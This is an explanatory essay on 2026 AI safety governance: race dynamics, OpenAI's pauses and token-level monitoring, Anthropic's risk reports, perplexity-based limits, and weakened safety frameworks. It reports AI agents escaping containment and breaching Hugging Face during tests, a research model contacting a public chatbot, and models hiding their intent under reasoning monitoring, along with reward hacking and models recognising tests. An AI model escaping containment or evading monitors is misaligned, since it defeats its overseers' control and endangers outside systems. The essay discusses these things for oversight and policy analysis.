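Brinton proposes that companies use only released models for their own research. A developer that wanted help from a stronger model would first have to make it safe enough for the public and accept the scrutiny of a launch. The rule could slow development considerably. In METR's interviews and polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These estimates are unreliable, and the company's overall progress had only about doubled, but staff clearly think the newer models help.

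The rule might also tempt a company to release a dangerous model early so that its researchers could start using it. The rule would need to specify whether a restricted release, such as Mythos 5's, counts as a release, and whether staff could use a public model with its safeguards removed. Outsiders would need access to internal records to check whether the company was complying.

Brinton's rule would have kept Model 2 out of Anthropic's research and might have prevented some of the trouble that Mythos Preview caused staff. It wouldn't have prevented the breach of Hugging Face or Anthropic's three cases, because those happened in tests that developers need to run to decide whether a model is fit for release. Preventing those incidents would take better isolation of the test environment, live monitoring, and staff with the authority to stop a run at the first warning.

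## Competition, pauses and proposals for common limits

Better isolation, live monitoring and a readiness to stop tests all slow a developer down. If its rivals don't do the same, it may lose customers, staff and investors to them. A company can therefore go faster than it thinks is safe because it expects others to go fast anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

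### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

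A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with s = 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it on average, so it gains 0.008. The extra risk of disaster matters only in the half of cases where the team wins, so it costs 0.005. Cutting safety pays, and the other team reasons in the same way. They stop when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

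s = µ ÷ (e × n) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5

The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team still wins half the time. An agreement to take full precautions would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.5, but each could then gain by secretly breaking it.

The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
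|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Danger usually rises with the number of teams, and it always falls as enmity between them decreases. Adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

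Surprisingly, the race in this model becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When everyone's capability is known, the leader has to keep its safety level low enough that the second team wouldn't gain by cutting its own to overtake. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose 0.5.

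The percentages don't apply to real companies, because the model leaves out too much. It has one race with one winner, while real developers release a flagship every few weeks and can correct mistakes in between. In the model, a losing team can't cause a disaster, but the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. The model also assumes that safety can only slow a team down, whereas real customers may prefer a reliable product and a developer can lose weeks of training to a breach. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would also have uncertain information and feel differently about different rivals. But the model shows how teams that all understand the danger can still take too few precautions.

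### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's case against one

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI decided to slow down, while Anthropic argued that it didn't need to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face breach, the company paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller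 runs before going ahead.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools with any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covered all tool use.

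The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference (running of models) that it covered. If it covered half of a company's inference, total inference computing would rise by about 10%. OpenAI didn't reveal what share it monitored, but told reporters that it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

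This is substantial spending on safety, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitoring works. OpenAI's earlier research found that monitoring a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide its intent. The pause had little immediate effect on customers. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra came out 16 days after the announcement.

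Four days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page risk report that a pause on its most capable models wasn't required if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a "script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

The two companies had similar but not identical evidence. OpenAI's agents had escaped containment after two months of warnings, while Anthropic's had reached the internet through a misconfiguration. OpenAI may have paused because it had more to repair, so the pause alone doesn't show that it was more careful than Anthropic. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom suggested another motive, telling Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

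Anthropic's argument is reasonable in principle, because a developer with adequate safeguards gains little from stopping. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the related argument that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. But outsiders had to take Anthropic's word that its safeguards were good enough and that its staff would follow them. They had some reason for doubt by November, when METR concluded that the August report had understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

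### METR's review of an earlier risk report

METR had already reviewed an argument of this kind in the automated research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR non-public evidence, including a draft of an internal review of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. This let the reviewers check how Anthropic had reached its conclusion as well as whether the conclusion sounded plausible.

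Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence of the overall risk, because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". Such an error matters more in a small survey. In a survey of ten people, counting one blank as a "no" would move the result by ten percentage points.

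METR's broader objection was that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it, and that this could also add to the danger. Anthropic's argument had overlooked this possibility. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, which makes the objection look stronger.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports after release that the model had automated an important field. If it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. So Anthropic was probably right about the model but hadn't shown it, and an outsider reading only the report couldn't have been very confident of either point.

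METR expected Anthropic to change the public version in response, so the review also led to a more accurate report. But the review covered only one section about one model. Checking a 186-page report in the same detail would take much longer, and Opus 4.6 was an easier case than the August models. The evidence that reassured METR came partly from months of public use, which doesn't exist for a model the company hasn't released.

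### Further delays in the autumn

OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model contacted a public chatbot. It said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but hasn't quantified this. Its flagship releases didn't slow noticeably, though the effect could appear later because the paused runs were for future models.

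Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and stronger alignment work before training began.

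Anthropic argued in August that it needn't pause, then delayed a model in November. The two positions are compatible because the August argument concerned its existing models and the delay concerned the next one. Starting pretraining later also avoids a problem with pausing just before release, which is that a finished model already exists by then and staff may be using it.

### Calls to slow down together

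In each of these delays, one company acted alone and risked losing ground to its rivals. In June, Anthropic had said that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up (BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026)).

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the time of GPT-4, proposed that developers base joint pauses on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing with that statement is easier than deciding what counts as "sufficiently dangerous" or pausing when a competitor hasn't.

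On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

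The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This wording probably made it easier for people who disagreed about the urgency to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who was clearly among the more worried, compared an AI that improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

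In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow capability growth now. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and his second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

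His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes it hard for competitors to cooperate. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

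Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models show these problems, so researchers could use the extra time to study them. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and testing among the things he would spend the time on.

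Altman and Elon Musk both supported Amodei's call but differed on what would slow down. Musk said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That would slow releases and widen the release gap without slowing capability growth. Altman accepted that development itself would go more slowly than it could. He also said companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules before acting. For example, OpenAI had started writing a safety case, an argument from evidence that a run would be safe, before major reinforcement learning runs (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

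The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September set no limit on capability growth. It called for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord isn't legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

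On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They called for risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace capability growth. Under the proposal, regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. A law would reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution, since American rivals would have to follow it too.

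### Perplexity as a common limit

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal on the same day. They wanted limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and society could relax those limits as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Shared standards would also keep cautious companies from being at a disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

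A common limit requires a common measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage it hasn't trained on and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

A lower number means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

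OpenAI tests its models mainly on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on this code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the model at 0.76. A fairly small improvement in prediction therefore came with a very large change in what the models could do.

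Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers would stop and check at this limit, which would be chosen partly because nobody can predict what lies beyond it, not because it marks a known danger.

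Perplexity has some advantages over other measures. Developers have tracked it for years, and benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

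Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued on 4 December that pretraining loss, which is another name for log-perplexity, isn't enough by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
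| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far more capable because of its reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. Likewise, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and he proposed using it with other measurements, which answers part of Kaplan's objection. For example, a rule for models with a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 145 would have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

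Kaplan's other objections are harder to answer. Once a measure becomes a target, developers have a reason to manipulate it. Developers also use different data, so it isn't clear how to compare their scores fairly. Worse, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards encourage reward hacking. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining also had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautioned that larger models are better at recognising tests, so this isn't strong evidence that more pretraining makes a model safer.

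Kaplan proposed combining capability benchmarks with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. He also suggested that a company wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. This would slow development at the point where AI contributes most to it, and would work regardless of how the company had made the model more capable.

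Publishing capability measures could increase risk. OpenAI recognised that its figures give competitors a clearer idea of how capable its models are, and in the race model, such knowledge can make every team take more risks. But companies can't agree on a capability limit without measuring capability. They also need to know what precautions their rivals are taking, which teams in the model can't check. Embedded evaluators could supply this information, so they would probably do more than perplexity figures to keep companies to an agreement.

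### The case against slowing

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by six weeks would mean about 11,500 more deaths. The actual number depends on whether slowing AI delays the treatment, since clinical trials can take years however good the model is. Both supporters and opponents of a slowdown should weigh such losses against the harm that a badly controlled system could do.

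About 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, according to Axios, so even a justified slowdown in AI development could hurt people with no connection to the industry. That exposure also gives governments and investors a strong reason to dismiss warnings.

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that make them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour it over competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed what they said. In June 2026 The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* objected that, within about two weeks, both companies had warned about rapid AI development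 and filed confidential papers to sell shares, and Anthropic had released Fable 5. Warnings require little of a company and could help it look responsible to investors.

The later pauses are better evidence of sincerity, because they took time and computing power that the companies could have used for new models, but the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to work out how much they gave up in total. The accusation of capture also doesn't fit the proposed limits especially well, since a cap on capability would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first and let weaker rivals catch up. Compulsory audits and expensive monitoring are more likely to protect large companies, because small developers would find them harder to afford. Even a rule that benefits its supporters can reduce the danger.

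Competition from China is the hardest objection to answer. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur. If American companies had a nine-month lead and slowed to half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the lead would disappear in 18 months. By then, the slowdown would have given the American companies nine extra months for safety work. America can't delay its models by more than its lead without falling behind, unless China slows down too. Amodei wants an extra "year or two", which is longer than the lead he describes, except perhaps at the top of his range.

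Amodei proposes keeping export controls on China while seeking an agreement with it. He rejects a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Export controls could slow Chinese developers and preserve some of the lead, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September essay. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an accident, but it wouldn't commit either to slowing down.

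## Safety commitments, staff dissent and the power to stop a release

A company can put safety ahead of its schedule only if someone inside it has the power to stop a launch and is willing to use it. Developers have published rules on when they would stop, but they can rewrite those rules, and several of the largest have done so since 2025.

### Promises to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to hold back a model whose capabilities had outpaced its safeguards, even if no rival did the same. Anthropic narrowed that commitment in February 2026. It now says it will delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

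Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises to act alone. The change fits the company's later warning, in June, about slowing down while less cautious rivals catch up. This argument is serious, but under the new wording the promise doesn't bind Anthropic when the race is closest, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead. Even with the weaker promise, the company postponed its next model in November.

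OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI retested a model with its safeguards in place and could release it only if it then scored below "High". The new version lets OpenAI release a "High" model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI called the retesting method flawed. It also gave faster releases as a reason for the change, writing that it could now release better models more often and needed tests that worked at that pace.

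The revised framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Outsiders could check some of these conditions, but not what Anthropic believes about its lead.

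OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model with "Critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" and restarted its largest training run while the April 2025 version was still in force. It accused OpenAI of improvising the safeguards. OpenAI did pause some training in August, so the promise may have had an effect. But a company writing the safety standard for a model it is about to sell has a strong incentive to set one the model can meet.

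Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause at set danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The article did not include either company's reasons. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, so its reviewers may judge such changes harshly.

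Zhu gives the example of a threshold that Google DeepMind made vaguer. The threshold used to be AI substantially accelerating research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Google DeepMind later removed the number and the dates and compared progress only with "historical rates". Google said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but this one became harder for an outsider to apply.

### Changes that companies didn't announce

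Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often developers change their frameworks without telling readers. Zhu collected 43 versions from 12 developers and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, matching each commitment in the older text with its counterpart in the newer one. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act or how binding it was. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of the change.

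Some announcements mentioned a group of commitments without explaining how they had changed. Zhu called these changes partially announced and calculated two rates:

strict silent rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient silent rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. The strict rate was 64% (252 changes) and the lenient rate was 30% (118). These are some of the revisions by the best-known developers:

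| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

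Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. By the strict measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, marked-up copies showing every edit. It published them for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which loosened its promise to pause. When it described that revision, it did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

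Zhu considered two explanations from research on organisations for why changelogs leave out weakenings more often than other changes. The theory that organisations display reassuring rules while acting differently fits this pattern better. The other explanation is "structural secrecy", in which specialists see only their own part of the work. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used it to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. It could explain why changelogs leave things out, but not why they favour leaving out weakenings. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to describe new measures.

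The percentages depend on many close judgements. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, but their overall rates were within a few percentage points of Zhu's on the same sample. Counting by framework section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%.

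The counts also weight every material change equally. Meta's revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones, but a framework can add that many and still drop the only commitment that would stop a release.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, can ask for more testing or advise against release. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it, so under the company's framework the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

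OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a major release until OpenAI had resolved safety concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is some of the best evidence that safety oversight can change a launch date, although he was describing a committee he runs, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed or for how long.

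When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company. But Not For Private Gain found that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and found no public sign that the committee had staff of its own. Part-time directors without staff depend heavily on what the company tells them. It isn't clear whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach.

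In November 2026 OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before staff can use a model for practical work and one before its release. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on product controls. OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board committee may oversee them, which leaves it unclear when either must be involved.

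The review before staff use fills an important gap, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. OpenAI has begun to add an earlier check by writing safety cases for major reinforcement learning runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls full safety cases a long-term aim, partly because it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

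Staff can also stop a release by persuading management. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

These checks depend on the people who measure a model's dangerous capabilities. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which did this work. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. Whether that arrangement weakened the work depends on how many people still do it and how much say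 they have over launches.

Executives have the main say at other developers too. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough for release. A leadership team made the decision under Meta's 2025 framework, and a corporate governance body made it under Google DeepMind's. People in these positions also answer for revenue and launch dates, so a board committee with its own staff would be a stronger check at any of these companies.

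### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, as well as a safety framework, and can face penalties for breaking the framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's approval before a release.

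A justification explains why a framework changed, but it needn't list every change. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu recommends that regulators require developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

OpenAI complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it leaves out the promise to halt development at "Critical" and applies mainly to released models. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself decides what level is acceptable.

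The newer document is broader in some ways. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI says its methods for assessing that risk are at an early stage. But the promise to halt development remains only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to leave their strictest rules out of the document the state can enforce.

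The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also depends on the wording of a rule. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, but it says the required safeguards apply only to models that can also work independently for long periods, which the Midas Project disputes.

The Preparedness Framework gives some support to both sides. Its safeguards for "High" cyber models include protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. However, the accompanying risk description refers to models that could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The Midas Project's reading follows the list of safeguards more closely, but OpenAI's is possible if the safeguard is meant only for the risk described beside it. The text alone doesn't prove a violation, though OpenAI wrote the rule and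 could have clarified it before the release. Not For Private Gain notes that some critics also say the release broke California law.

### Resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The complaint about computing power is the more useful evidence because company records could confirm or refute it. But it describes OpenAI more than two years ago, under different rules and with much weaker models.

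In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) connected the departures to ethical concerns and the speed of product updates, but acknowledged that the reasons varied. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that an Anthropic researcher who left that Monday did so partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher cited ethical concerns. The number of departures therefore does not show how many people left over ethical concerns.

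Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, offers a more direct comparison because he had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI over three years. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

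Two current Anthropic employees backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior staff were more worried, and that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

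This is good evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic think the risk is high, and it somewhat supports Coxon's claim about the race. It is weaker evidence about release decisions, because in the remarks that Nolan and Huamani quote, none of the three named a model that Anthropic released against the advice of its safety staff.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

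OpenAI said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said that the breach went beyond what their open letter described, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages. The investigation reportedly began after a September article about Astra's design.

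The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

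Some facts fit OpenAI's account. All three researchers had publicly expressed alarm about AI while they worked there. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak as having written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. So OpenAI probably didn't fire them for public criticism alone. Secrecy about model designs isn't unusual, since Anthropic tells its own staff not to share them with METR.

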